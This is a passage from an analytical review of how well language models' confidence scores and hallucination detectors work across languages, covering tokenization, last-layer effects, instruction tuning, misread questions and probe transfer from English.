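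On average, the probabilities readers assigned ranged from 34% to 60% in Japanese and from 47% to 69% in Italian. Italian and Hindi readers gave the least certain phrases higher probabilities than most other groups did, while Japanese readers gave the most certain phrases lower ones. A system that translates its hedges literally could therefore convey the wrong degree of certainty. But each language's readers rated different phrases, so some of the difference may come from GPT-5 mini's wording. Readers of the same language also sometimes disagreed. For example, some Japanese readers took a double hedge to mean almost no confidence, while others took it to mean moderate doubt.

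When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 49% and 54%. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for hedges, which had better calibration and discrimination than token probabilities or stated percentages across 80 models. That test used MMLU-Pro, a difficult English-language exam, so it does not show whether the advantage holds in other languages.

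### Newer and larger models

Model size made little difference in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Llama models. Averaged across the languages of MMMLU, the small LLaMA3 had an ECE of 22.4% and an AUROC of 64%, compared with 23.5% and 65% for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. Terranova and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, but this was a trend across all seven languages together. It doesn't show whether the gap between languages narrowed, because a model can improve in every language while the gap stays the same.

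From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the ECE gap between English and other languages shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6. The AUROC gap grew slightly, from 8.1 points to 8.9, although AUROC rose both in English and in other languages. Qwen3's training data covered about four times as many languages, but it also contained twice as much text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding languages.

A newer model can even be worse in a particular language. Du and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.8 was 21.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, compared with 16.3 for the older Qwen3.5 and 3.9 for Gemma 4. The decision models built on Qwen3.8 also became 5.3 points more overconfident in Tamil, compared with 1.5 for those built on Gemma 4. Instruction tuning on high-resource languages can also raise confidence in low-resource ones without a matching gain in accuracy, according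 to research cited in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026).

Evidence on the leading closed models is scarce. The studies led by Zhou, Terranova and Du all used open models, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* included closed models but tested them only in English. Alfarano and colleagues' results give some reason to expect verbalised confidence to work better in large closed models than in small open ones. But Du and colleagues warn that proprietary models may behave differently from those they tested, so neither LLaMA3's large gap nor the small gap in decision models is a safe estimate for closed models.

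## Why would confidence be less informative in some languages?

On multiple-choice exam questions in English, LLaMA3's confidence averaged 68% for right answers and 44% for wrong ones. In 14 other languages, Zhou and colleagues measured averages of only 38% and 32%. This difference is so small that many wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones.

More lucky guesses explain part of this, but there are probably other causes, because language was still associated with calibration after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Some possible causes shift every score in a language by a similar amount, which harms only calibration. Causes that affect some answers more than others also harm the ranking of answers by confidence.

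### More tokens per word

Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text that is mostly in a few large languages, so they split words from other languages into more pieces. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured this on the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, the median African language needed 1.9 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic needed 7.4 times as many. The best tokenizer in the comparison, from Google's Gemma 4, still averaged 2.4 times as many. The ratio for a whole sentence is probably lower in languages like Amharic, where one word can express what takes several words in English.

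Suppose a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.8. A two-token answer then has a probability of 0.8² = 0.64. If the same answer takes six tokens in another language, its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first answer and reject the second, even though every token in both had the same probability.

Length normalisation removes this gap, because the average per token is 0.8 in both cases. But it can also hide uncertainty. The first token often determines the name, and the remaining tokens only complete it. If the first token has a probability of 0.4 and the rest are almost certain, the normalised score is 0.4^(1/2) = 0.63 for a two-token name and 0.4^(1/6) = 0.86 for a six-token name, even though both names have a probability of about 0.4.

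If every answer in a language had six tokens, a separate threshold for that language would solve both problems, because the order of the scores would not change. When answers differ in length, the ranking becomes less reliable. A two-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.6 gets a normalised score of 0.77, which is below the six-token answer's 0.86, even though the six-token answer has a lower total probability. This happens in English too, but it may be more common in languages where the tokenizer splits all but a few frequent words.

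The arithmetic shows that tokenisation can distort scores, but how much it does so in practice is less clear. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared token fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. They fitted a line predicting accuracy from fertility for each of ten models on each of five subjects. All 50 lines sloped downwards. The slope was statistically significant for 24 of them, and for 12 after correcting for the number of tests. The steepest line was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 18.5 percentage points.

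Lundin and colleagues point out that these correlations cannot separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training text. A language with little text gets few whole words in the tokenizer's vocabulary and also gives the model less to learn from. Two of their models suggest that tokenisation does not explain the whole gap between English and the African languages. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 use the same tokenizer, but the gap was 34 points for V3 and 23 for R1, which reasons before it answers.

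Lundin and colleagues also measured accuracy, not confidence. They cite experiments on European languages in which the choice of tokenizer affected performance, but these don't show how it affects confidence. A controlled test would involve training two models on the same text with different tokenizers, then comparing how informative their confidence scores are. Answer length cannot explain the gap on Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, because the score is the probability of a single letter. Splitting the question into many pieces could still contribute to the gap if it makes the question harder for the model to process.

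### Several ways to write one answer

A correct answer can have a low sequence probability because the model's probability is split among several spellings. Suppose a model is asked for the seat of Irion County, which is Mertzon, and has to write the name in Bengali script, where three spellings are plausible. If it gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the correct town has a total probability of 0.90, but the sequence probability of the model's answer is only 0.40. A wrong answer to another question, with one possible spelling and a probability of 0.55, would rank above it in confidence.

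Grammar can also make confidence less informative. Token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing, as Kossen and colleagues point out, and languages with many word forms or unsettled spellings allow more uncertainty about phrasing. In Finnish, for example, both "Helsinki" and "Helsingissä" ("in Helsinki") may be acceptable answers to a question about where something is. Semantic entropy should avoid this problem if its comparison tool recognises equivalent answers.

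Researchers have measured one narrow version of this effect. A tokenizer splits each word in one standard way, but a model also gives some probability to other splits of the same letters, such as "c" followed by "ab" instead of the single token "cab". The usual score counts only the standard split. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the total probability over all splits for BLOOM, a small multilingual model. Counting the other splits improved the log-probability of text by 0.1% in French and Spanish, but by 1.0% in Urdu and 1.3% in Basque.

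For a Basque name of ten characters, the average difference would make the probability about 11% too low, turning 0.50 into 0.45. For a French name, the error would be less than 1%. The error can be much larger for rare words, and answers to factual questions are often rare names. In a test of the English model GPT-2, the standard split of words such as "temnospondyls" received less than half of the probability. Even so, the average effect looks too small to explain much of the gap between languages.

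Different spellings and word forms could spread an answer's probability more widely than different ways of splitting the same text into tokens do, but there seems to be no direct test of this. Researchers could ask speakers of a language to list every acceptable form of each answer, add up the model's probabilities for those forms, and check whether the total is better than the probability of a single form at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

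### The last layer

The two causes above concern how a model writes its answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network, using a method called early decoding. It takes the matrix $W$ that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores and applies it to the hidden states of earlier layers, which have the same length:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell), \qquad \text{conf}_\ell = p_\ell(\hat{y})$$

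Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer chosen at the last layer. Suppose the last layer chooses Harbor Beach with 55% probability, while layer 29 gives Harbor Beach 30% and Mertzon 45%. The method keeps Harbor Beach as the answer but uses its probability at layer 29, so the confidence falls from 55% to 30%.

In English, LLaMA3's calibration kept improving up to the last layer. In most other languages, it peaked somewhere between layer 24 and the end of the 32-layer network, then worsened. Using layer 29 instead of the last layer lowered the expected calibration error by more than 13 points in German and more than 16 in Hindi, but made calibration slightly worse in English. Zhou and colleagues found the same late-intermediate peak in all eight model families and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

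Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that the last layers adapt it to output that is mostly English. This adaptation would preserve the confidence signal in English but degrade it in other languages. The explanation fits their finding that the models with the most English-centred training had the largest gaps. But those models also differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the explanation by altering the last layers or the training data.

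A lower ECE at an earlier layer also doesn't prove that the layer has better information about which answers are right. On the Bengali mathematics problems, of which LLaMA3 solved only 18%, the ECE of the margin score was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. An ECE that low means the average margin at layer 23 must have been between 16% and 20%. A score of about 18% on every problem would also give a low ECE, without separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also picked the layer using the same problems on which they reported its ECE, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new problems.

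AUROC is a better test than ECE of whether an earlier layer has more information. When Zhou and colleagues used separate validation data to choose one layer for all languages, LLaMA3's AUROC on exam questions rose from 64% to 71%, so the earlier layer ranked answers better. Aya's AUROC fell from 68% to 67% on the same questions, although its ECE improved by seven points. On reading-comprehension questions, Aya's AUROC fell from 73% to 67%. The last layer therefore seems to lose ranking information in LLaMA3 but not in Aya.

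The benefit was also small on factual questions without answer options, the task closest to hallucination detection. Using one earlier layer lowered LLaMA3's average ECE outside English only from 25.7% to 24.0% on new questions, and raised it in English from 15.5% to 25.0%.

Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, found an even earlier peak in the same Llama model, with calibration on reading-comprehension questions best at around layers 10 to 17. Accuracy on questions in their original language was highest at the last layer, so much of this early peak may be trivial. A layer too early to distinguish the right answer would give each of four options about 25% and be right about 25% of the time, making it perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by always judging the answer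 from the last layer.

Some of the last layer's poor calibration may arise because the model gives probability to tokens other than the four answer letters. LLaMA3's average confidence in its chosen option was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese. If the four letters' probabilities added up to one, the highest could never be below 25%, so some probability must have gone to other tokens, perhaps a space or a Japanese word that would come before the letter. That would lower the measured confidence even if the model strongly favored one option over the other three. This can't be the whole explanation, because both the gap between languages and the late-intermediate peak remained when Zhou and colleagues scored the options in other ways, including one that made the four probabilities add up to one.

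### Instruction tuning

Companies turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions and good responses, mostly in English or a few other large languages. This training normally sets the target probability at 100% for the next token of the response and 0% for every other token, which pushes the model towards high confidence. The model could also become more confident in languages missing from the instructions, even though it has learned nothing new in them to justify it.

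Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested this with a controlled experiment. They took three base models, tuned each on three instruction datasets, and compared the results with the originals on exam questions in 42 languages. Because only the tuning changed, the differences show its effect. These are the ECEs for three of the languages:

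| Model | Tuning data | English | Bengali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 2.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| | Alpaca | 13.5% | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| | OpenHermes | 7.4% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| | Tulu 3 | 9.2% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.2% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Alpaca | 23.4% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| | OpenHermes | 7.1% | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| | Tulu 3 | 11.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 3.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
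| | Alpaca | 24.9% | 22.7% | 13.8% |
| | OpenHermes | 31.1% | 37.3% | 18.7% |
| | Tulu 3 | 17.4% | 22.2% | 14.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning raises confidence in low-resource languages with little or no gain in accuracy, and most of their results support this. But tuning also harmed calibration in English, often by more than in the low-resource languages. Of the nine tuned models, five lost more calibration in Bengali than in English and four lost less. In Amharic, every model lost less than in English, and two became slightly better calibrated. On a harder set of exam questions in 29 languages, Mistral's average ECE also fell with two of the three datasets. The experiment shows that instruction tuning can cause overconfidence, but not that it causes a gap between English and other languages.

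A second intervention, label smoothing, supports the explanation that training targets cause the overconfidence. It sets the target probability of the correct token to about 90% instead of 100% and divides the rest among the other tokens. For the Gemma model tuned on OpenHermes, the ECE again changed in the same direction in both languages, falling from 31.1% to 4.5% in English and from 37.3% to 4.6% in Bengali.

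Tuning by large companies may still have created a calibration gap between languages. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated in both English and Bengali. Zhou and colleagues tested Meta's instruction-tuned version and found an ECE of 4.6% in English and 24.9% in Bengali. Meta's tuning was far more extensive than the tuning in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and it included training on people's preferences between answers. But the two studies scored the options differently, so the comparison cannot show that Meta's tuning was responsible. Testing the base and tuned versions with the same questions and scoring would be fairly easy, and should include AUROC, which Huang and colleagues did not report.

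### Misunderstood questions

A model that misreads a question may correctly solve a different one, and its confidence then applies to that other question. Kang and Kim (2026) give a Swahili example in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*. Two sisters adopt 7 kittens. Their cat Patchy then has three times as many kittens as they adopted, and their other cat, Trixie, has 12. The correct total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b instead gave Patchy three times as many kittens as Trixie and answered 7 + 36 + 12 = 55.

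The model's chain of thought contained repeated doubts about what the Swahili phrases meant, including whether the 7 animals were kittens or adult cats. Its final response presented the calculation with no sign of doubt. Kang and Kim found that reasoning models' uncertainty about a question often appeared in the chain of thought but not in the response that users usually see.

To find out how common misunderstandings are, they gave four models 1,250 school-level mathematics problems, 125 in each of ten languages including English. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether each wrong answer came from a serious misunderstanding of the question:

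| Model | Wrong answers | Misunderstood the question | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 433 | 358 | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 346 | 292 | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 157 | 92 | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 142 | 59 | 42% |

The smallest model misunderstood 29% of all the problems and the largest 5%, so the best current models may rarely misread questions this simple. GPT-4.1 translated the Yoruba and Zulu problems, and some of the misunderstandings may have come from bad translations.

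Translating questions into English gives causal evidence that language comprehension limits accuracy. When Mitra and Agrawal translated reading-comprehension questions from Urdu and Yoruba, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, and its ECE fell from 9.4% to 6.5%. On harder exam questions in the same languages, translation raised accuracy from 29% to 36% but made the model's confidence less reliable, increasing ECE from 12.8% to 18.2%.

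Translation did not improve their Llama model's accuracy on the reading-comprehension questions, which was 44% in Urdu and Yoruba after translation, compared with 82% in the high-resource languages. This is odd, because the dataset contains the same questions in every language, and a fully translated Yoruba question should be about as easy as the English original. The figures may include questions that were only partly in English, so they are weak evidence against the comprehension explanation.

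Misreading a question should harm the ranking most when the model misreads it the same way every time, because its repeated answers then agree. If the misreadings varied, the answers would disagree and reveal the problem. Neither study measured how often each kind of misreading occurs.

A model's samples can also agree simply because it repeats a default answer. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), a LLaMA model was least accurate in Thai, but its most common answer led the second most common by a wider margin in Thai than in any other language. The researchers' best guess is that the model fell back on one "safe" label when it was unsure. If so, agreement between samples would be highest where the model was least able to answer.

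Models' uncertainty seems to show more clearly on factual questions. Datta and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token that models generated and found it consistently low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones, where the models also made more mistakes. Some of that entropy may reflect uncertainty about spelling, though, which would make it less useful for finding errors.

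Another result seems to count against the comprehension explanation. Alfarano and colleagues found that the gap in the reliability of confidence closed when models reasoned in English while the questions stayed in their original language. If misreading the question were the main cause of the gap, changing only the language of the reasoning should have helped less. But a model that reasons in English may first translate the question, which could improve its understanding.

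### Tools that compare meanings

Researchers still compute semantic entropy with entailment classifiers trained on English sentence pairs. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses DeBERTa, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses RoBERTa by default. These classifiers are reasonable for English answers, but they could group Amharic answers badly even if the model that wrote them was well calibrated.

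A classifier that misses paraphrases raises the entropy, as in the earlier Irion County example. If it missed every paraphrase, five differently worded samples would always form five groups, with an entropy of log 5 = 1.61, the highest possible value. If it treated all text in an unfamiliar script as equivalent, it would put every answer in one group, and the entropy would be zero even when the answers disagreed. In either extreme, every question in the language gets the same score and AUROC falls to 50%. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes would do less damage but would still cause some correct answers to rank below wrong ones.

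Datta and colleagues avoided English-only classifiers by grouping answers with LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages in a common space, so their results can't show how much harm an English-trained classifier does. Hoche and colleagues showed that entailment classifiers can fail to match correct answers of different lengths even in English. Failures in other languages are therefore likely, but this finding doesn't show how common they are.

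No published test appears to isolate this cause. To do so, researchers could group the same set of sampled answers in, say, Amharic three times, using an English classifier, a multilingual one and Amharic speakers. Any difference in AUROC would then come only from the grouping. This would require fewer resources than tests that involve training a model, and it would show whether some reported failures of semantic entropy are due to the classifier that compares the answers.

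### Which causes affect ranking, and which affect calibration?

| Proposed cause | Ranking | Calibration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens per answer | Worse if answers vary in length | Too low for raw probability, often too high after normalisation | Arithmetic, and a correlation with accuracy; no controlled test on confidence |
| Several spellings or word forms | Worse if some answers have more forms than others | Too low | Small effect measured for token splits; no test for spellings or word forms |
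| Last layer adapted to English | Worse in LLaMA3, not in Aya | Worse in most languages | Direct comparison of layers; no controlled test of why they differ |
| Instruction tuning | Not measured | Usually too high, in English as well | Controlled experiment, which found no consistent extra harm outside English |
| Misunderstood questions | Probably worse, especially if the misreading is consistent | Probably too high | Translation experiments show an effect on accuracy, with mixed results for calibration |
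| English-trained comparison tools | Probably worse for semantic entropy | Does not apply directly, since entropy is not a probability | No direct test |

Different causes also affect different detectors. On multiple-choice questions, answer length, spelling and comparison tools cannot explain why the probability of a single letter works worse outside English, but the last layer, instruction tuning and misunderstood questions could, along with lower accuracy. When a model writes its answers freely, all six could contribute, and no experiment has yet measured how much each does.

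## Do detectors get worse as fast as the models they check?

A model that often answers wrongly in Bengali may still have internal signals that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Datta and colleagues tested this most directly, and their results depend on the task. On factual recall, the models lost about half or more of their accuracy in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but probes trained in those languages usually lost no more than about 10% of their AUROC. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probes declined about as fast as the models after adjustment for guessing.

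### The experiment

No suitable set of factual questions existed in all five languages, so Datta and colleagues built one, mTREx. It comes from TREx, an English collection of facts from Wikipedia, and its questions are about a place's capital, the country it is in or its official language. GPT-4o-mini translated about 2,500 questions of each kind into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The researchers checked 600 translated pairs and judged about 90% correct. They also added about 5,000 exam questions in science and the humanities, available in every language except Urdu.

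Four models answered the questions: Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The probe design came from *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023), where it reached an AUROC of up to 81% in English. It reads the last layer when the model produces the first token of its answer. One version uses the output of the layer's attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the other uses the output of the fully connected part, which processes the result. Datta and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the questions in a language and tested it on the rest.

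These are the averages over the four models. Each cell gives the models' accuracy, then the AUROC of the fully connected probe:

| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% / 79% | 64% / 75% | 32% / 71% | 28% / 74% | 26% / 70% |
| Countries | 78% / 84% | 51% / 90% | 34% / 76% | 28% / 82% | 27% / 79% |
| Official languages | 81% / 83% | 74% / 86% | 41% / 83% | 31% / 82% | 38% / 86% |
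| Science exams | 61% / 80% | 54% / 75% | 42% / 70% | 42% / 66% | – |
| Humanities exams | 66% / 79% | 56% / 75% | 46% / 66% | 42% / 62% | – |

The three kinds of factual question, three lower-resource languages and four models make 36 combinations. In 30 of them, the probe's AUROC fell by no more than about 10% from its English level, and in some it rose.

Datta and colleagues also tested semantic entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares word sequences instead of meanings. On average, both did worse than the probes in every language. Semantic entropy's score on capitals fell from 71% in English to 59% in Urdu, but its score on official languages stayed at 68% to 69%. The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained on about 2,000 labelled answers in the test language and the other methods used none.

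The SelfCheckGPT results also look unstable. For the smaller Mistral model on English capitals, the AUROC was 71% with 20 samples, but the average over runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples was only 58%, so the two shorter runs must have averaged close to chance. Semantic entropy barely changed with the number of samples.

### A ratio that depends on tiny differences

To compare the two declines, Datta and colleagues defined the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio, or TPHR. For a language $L$, it is

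$$\text{TPHR}(L) = \log_{10}\frac{|\text{Accuracy}(\text{English}) - \text{Accuracy}(L)|}{|\text{AUROC}(\text{English}) - \text{AUROC}(L)|}$$

A TPHR of 0 means accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points. A TPHR of 1 means accuracy changed by ten times as many points as AUROC.

The highest TPHR for a fully connected probe was 1.71, for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on capitals in Bengali. The model's accuracy fell 51 points, from 80% in English to 29% in Bengali, while the probe's AUROC rose one point, from 76% to 77%. The TPHR is the logarithm of the ratio between these two changes, which is 51. If the AUROC had changed by two points, the ratio would have been 25.5 and the TPHR 1.41.

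A one-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. When Datta and colleagues retrained this probe 20 times on different splits of the data, its AUROC typically varied by two to three points between runs, and averaged 74.2% in English and 73.7% in Bengali. That half-point difference would give a TPHR of 2.01. A very high TPHR mostly indicates that the change in AUROC was too small to measure, so the exact value means little.

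The formula also ignores the direction of the change. On German questions about countries, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 27 points of accuracy while its probe gained seven points of AUROC, which gives a TPHR of 0.59. If the probe had lost one point instead, the TPHR would have been 1.43, which looks better even though the probe would have performed worse.

### Allowing for chance

Percentage drops in AUROC look small partly because even a useless probe scores 50%. On science questions, the smaller Mistral model's probe fell from 76% to 52% in Bengali, losing 32% of its AUROC but 24 of its 26 points above chance. On humanities questions, its AUROC in Bengali was 51%.

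That model answered 23% and 26% of the same questions correctly, about the level of guessing, and no probe can predict which guesses will be correct. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model still answered 64% and 63% of the Bengali questions correctly, and its probes kept AUROCs of 75% and 72%.

A fairer comparison uses each score's margin above chance, and by that measure the probes were hardly more robust than the models. On the humanities questions, the models' average accuracy was 41 points above chance in English and 17 in Bengali, while the probes' AUROC was 29 points above chance in English and 12 in Bengali. Both margins shrank by nearly 60%. On the science questions, the models' margin shrank by 53% and the probes' by 47%.

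On factual recall, by contrast, the probe declined much less than the model's accuracy. A model that knows nothing about capitals will get almost none right, so the fall from 77% to 28% in Bengali is a loss of 64%. The probe's margin above chance shrank from 29 points to 24, a loss of 17%. Semantic entropy declined nearly as much as accuracy on capitals. Its margin was 57% smaller in Urdu than in English, while accuracy was 66% lower.

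### Why did the probes hold up on factual questions?

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is easier than answering. A probe chooses between two labels in every language, while a model has to choose among many thousands of tokens, and those used for Bengali or Urdu were rare in its training text.

Their evidence compares entropies from two different tasks. For the larger Mistral model, the entropy of the first answer token on capitals rose from 0.325 in English to 1.762 in Urdu, while the entropy of its probe's output on questions about countries rose only from 0.300 to 0.336. On capitals, the probe's entropy more than doubled, from 0.212 to 0.455. It could not have risen as high as the token entropy, because the maximum with two labels is 0.69. Low entropy also shows only that a probe's output is confident, not that it is accurate. On capitals, the probes' outputs were less confident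 in German than in Urdu, but they ranked answers better in German.

The first half of the explanation does not fit every model either. Bengali was the only language in which the smaller Llama model's first-token entropy was much higher than in English. In Hindi and Urdu it was similar or lower, yet accuracy on capitals fell from 74% in English to 32% in Hindi and 28% in Urdu.

A task with only two labels can still be hard. On the exam questions, the probes chose between the same two labels, and their accuracy sometimes fell to chance.

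#### Clues in the question

The probes may also have used the shortcut suspected in English, learning which kinds of question a model gets right. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a detector can perform in English using only such clues. They trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, giving it only a representation of the question from a separate, very small language model. Without access to Llama's hidden states or answers, the classifier had an AUROC between 67% and 83% on six datasets.

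The highest figure was for ParaRel, a dataset of facts in which Llama did well on some subjects and badly on others. When Seo and colleagues tested the classifier on subjects missing from its training data, its AUROC fell from 83% to 58%. A probe of Llama's own hidden states fell from 89% to 70% in the same test, so the probe did contain information about the model, but less than one would infer from the 89%.

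Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of question, so a probe can't use the kind of question, the most obvious clue, to predict errors. But it could still learn that a model usually gets the capitals of countries right and rarely gets the seats of small counties right. This rule would work about as well in Bengali as in English, and would produce a stable AUROC even if the model had no internal signal of its uncertainty in Bengali. A classifier trained on only the questions in each language would show how much of the AUROC comes from such rules.

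#### Errors in the labels

The rule for marking answers probably exaggerates how much accuracy the models lost. It counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer. When a person checked 50 of the larger Llama model's answers for each task and language, the rule was wrong for 18% of Bengali answers about capitals and 20% of those in German, Hindi and Urdu. Most of these errors were correct names that the rule rejected because they were spelled differently.

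That model's measured accuracy on questions about capital cities in Bengali was 37%. If every marking error there was a correct answer marked wrong, its true accuracy was about 55%, and the gap to its English score of 86% shrinks from 49 points to 31. The model would still have done much worse in Bengali, but the contrast with the probe would be smaller.

Marking errors can raise or lower AUROC. Random errors would lower it, but if the marking rule consistently rejected the usual name for one country, a probe could score well just by recognising questions about that country. A consistent error like this might explain the odd German result, where all four models lost between 23 and 28 points of accuracy on countries while the average AUROC rose from 84% to 90%. Such similar losses in four models suggest a problem with the questions or the marking.

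*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) found an even sharper contrast between model accuracy and detector performance. Three models answered questions about a supplied passage. The share of correct answers fell from 86% in English to 24% in Hindi for a Llama model, and from 61% to under 1% for a Mistral model. Yet probes trained in Hindi had AUROCs of at least 89%, compared with 77% to 84% for those trained in English.

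These figures need even more caution than those for mTREx. Accuracy under 1% on 2,242 Hindi questions means at most 22 correct answers, too few for a reliable AUROC. Singh marked answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question would usually count as a hallucination. A probe could then do well by predicting the language of the answer. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, and wrote their prompts to prevent it.

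### The same AUROC can let through more errors

Even if a probe ranks answers equally well in two languages, the answers it accepts can be much less reliable in one of them. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is $a$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{0.8a}{0.8a + 0.2(1-a)}$$

For 100 answers from each of two models, this gives:

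| | Model is 80% accurate | Model is 30% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 64 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 14 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 94% | 63% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but more than a third of the answers a user of the second model sees are false. For 94% of those answers to be correct, the detector could accept only about 2% of wrong answers while still accepting 80% of correct ones. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would have to rise from about 88% to 98%.

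This calculation makes the case with the highest TPHR look much less reassuring. An AUROC of 77% is consistent with accepting 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, 90% of the answers accepted from the larger Mistral model on capitals would be correct in English, but only 49% in Bengali. The probe would still be useful in Bengali, where it would block about 50 wrong answers for every 100 answers the model gave, compared with 14 in English.

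A developer can set a stricter threshold for Bengali and accept fewer answers. Whether this works depends on how often the most confident answers are wrong, and AUROC is a poor measure of that because it averages over all thresholds. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show the problem in English. They chose thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted answers below a target, then checked that rate on new questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not get the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. When the target was strict, the actual error rate was well above it.

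The cause was confident errors. For a Qwen model on trivia questions, semantic entropy had a good AUROC of 84%, but many right and wrong answers had an entropy of almost zero, so no threshold could separate them. Adding a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers generally helped, but less reliably on the dataset where the models' accuracy was lowest. The probe may therefore also be less reliable in languages where models are usually wrong.

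### Training in English or in all languages

The stable results on factual recall also depended on labelled answers in the test language. Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes trained only on English, and with probes trained on every language together. These are the average AUROCs for the fully connected probe in German and Bengali:

| Task | German: trained in German | In English | In all languages | Bengali: trained in Bengali | In English | In all languages |
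|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 75% | 66% | 73% | 74% | 53% | 73% |
| Countries | 90% | 57% | 89% | 82% | 64% | 81% |
| Official languages | 86% | 67% | 85% | 82% | 54% | 79% |
| Science exams | 75% | 73% | 75% | 66% | 61% | 66% |
| Humanities exams | 75% | 73% | 74% | 62% | 60% | 62% |

On factual questions, English-trained probes lost most of their value in Bengali. A lack of training text can't be the whole reason, because the largest single loss was on German questions about countries. On the exam questions, English-trained probes did almost as well as probes trained in the test language. In every language, the exam prompts asked for a letter from A to D, so the probe always read the model's state at a similar point. On the factual questions, the first token of the answer was usually part of a name, often in another script.

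Datta and colleagues tried reading more tokens on three models by averaging the states of up to ten answer tokens. This raised the English-trained probe's AUROC on German questions about countries from 55% to 70%, but it did not help in Bengali.

They explain the failure with a simple example. Suppose a hidden state is a single number, which in English is around −5 for wrong answers and 5 for correct ones, while in Urdu it is around 10 for wrong answers and −10 for correct ones. Correct and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but a threshold learned in English misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer. In that example, the English probe's AUROC in Urdu would be close to 0%. The actual average AUROCs in Urdu were between 52% and 56%, so the direction learned in English seems to have been mostly uninformative there rather than reversed.

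Training on all languages restored nearly all of the lost AUROC, but it did no better than training on the test language alone, despite using four or five times as much data. One probe can therefore serve five languages, but the combined data included about 2,000 labelled answers in each test language, so the result does not show that labels from other languages can replace missing Bengali ones.

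## Can a detector trained in one language work in another?

Far more labelled answers exist in English than in Bengali or Urdu, so a detector trained in one language that also worked in another would save a lot of labelling. Datta and colleagues found that probes trained in English lost most of their usefulness on factual questions in other languages. Detectors that use more of the network have often transferred better, but their results vary so much between models and language pairs that none is dependable yet.

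### Do languages share hidden states?

A probe learns a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can work in a second language only if roughly the same direction separates them there. There is some reason to expect this in multilingual models, because their middle layers represent much of a text's meaning in a form that languages share, while the layers near the input and output tend to be specific to each language. The question about Irion County could therefore produce similar hidden states in the middle layers in English and Bengali, although the two versions have few tokens in common.

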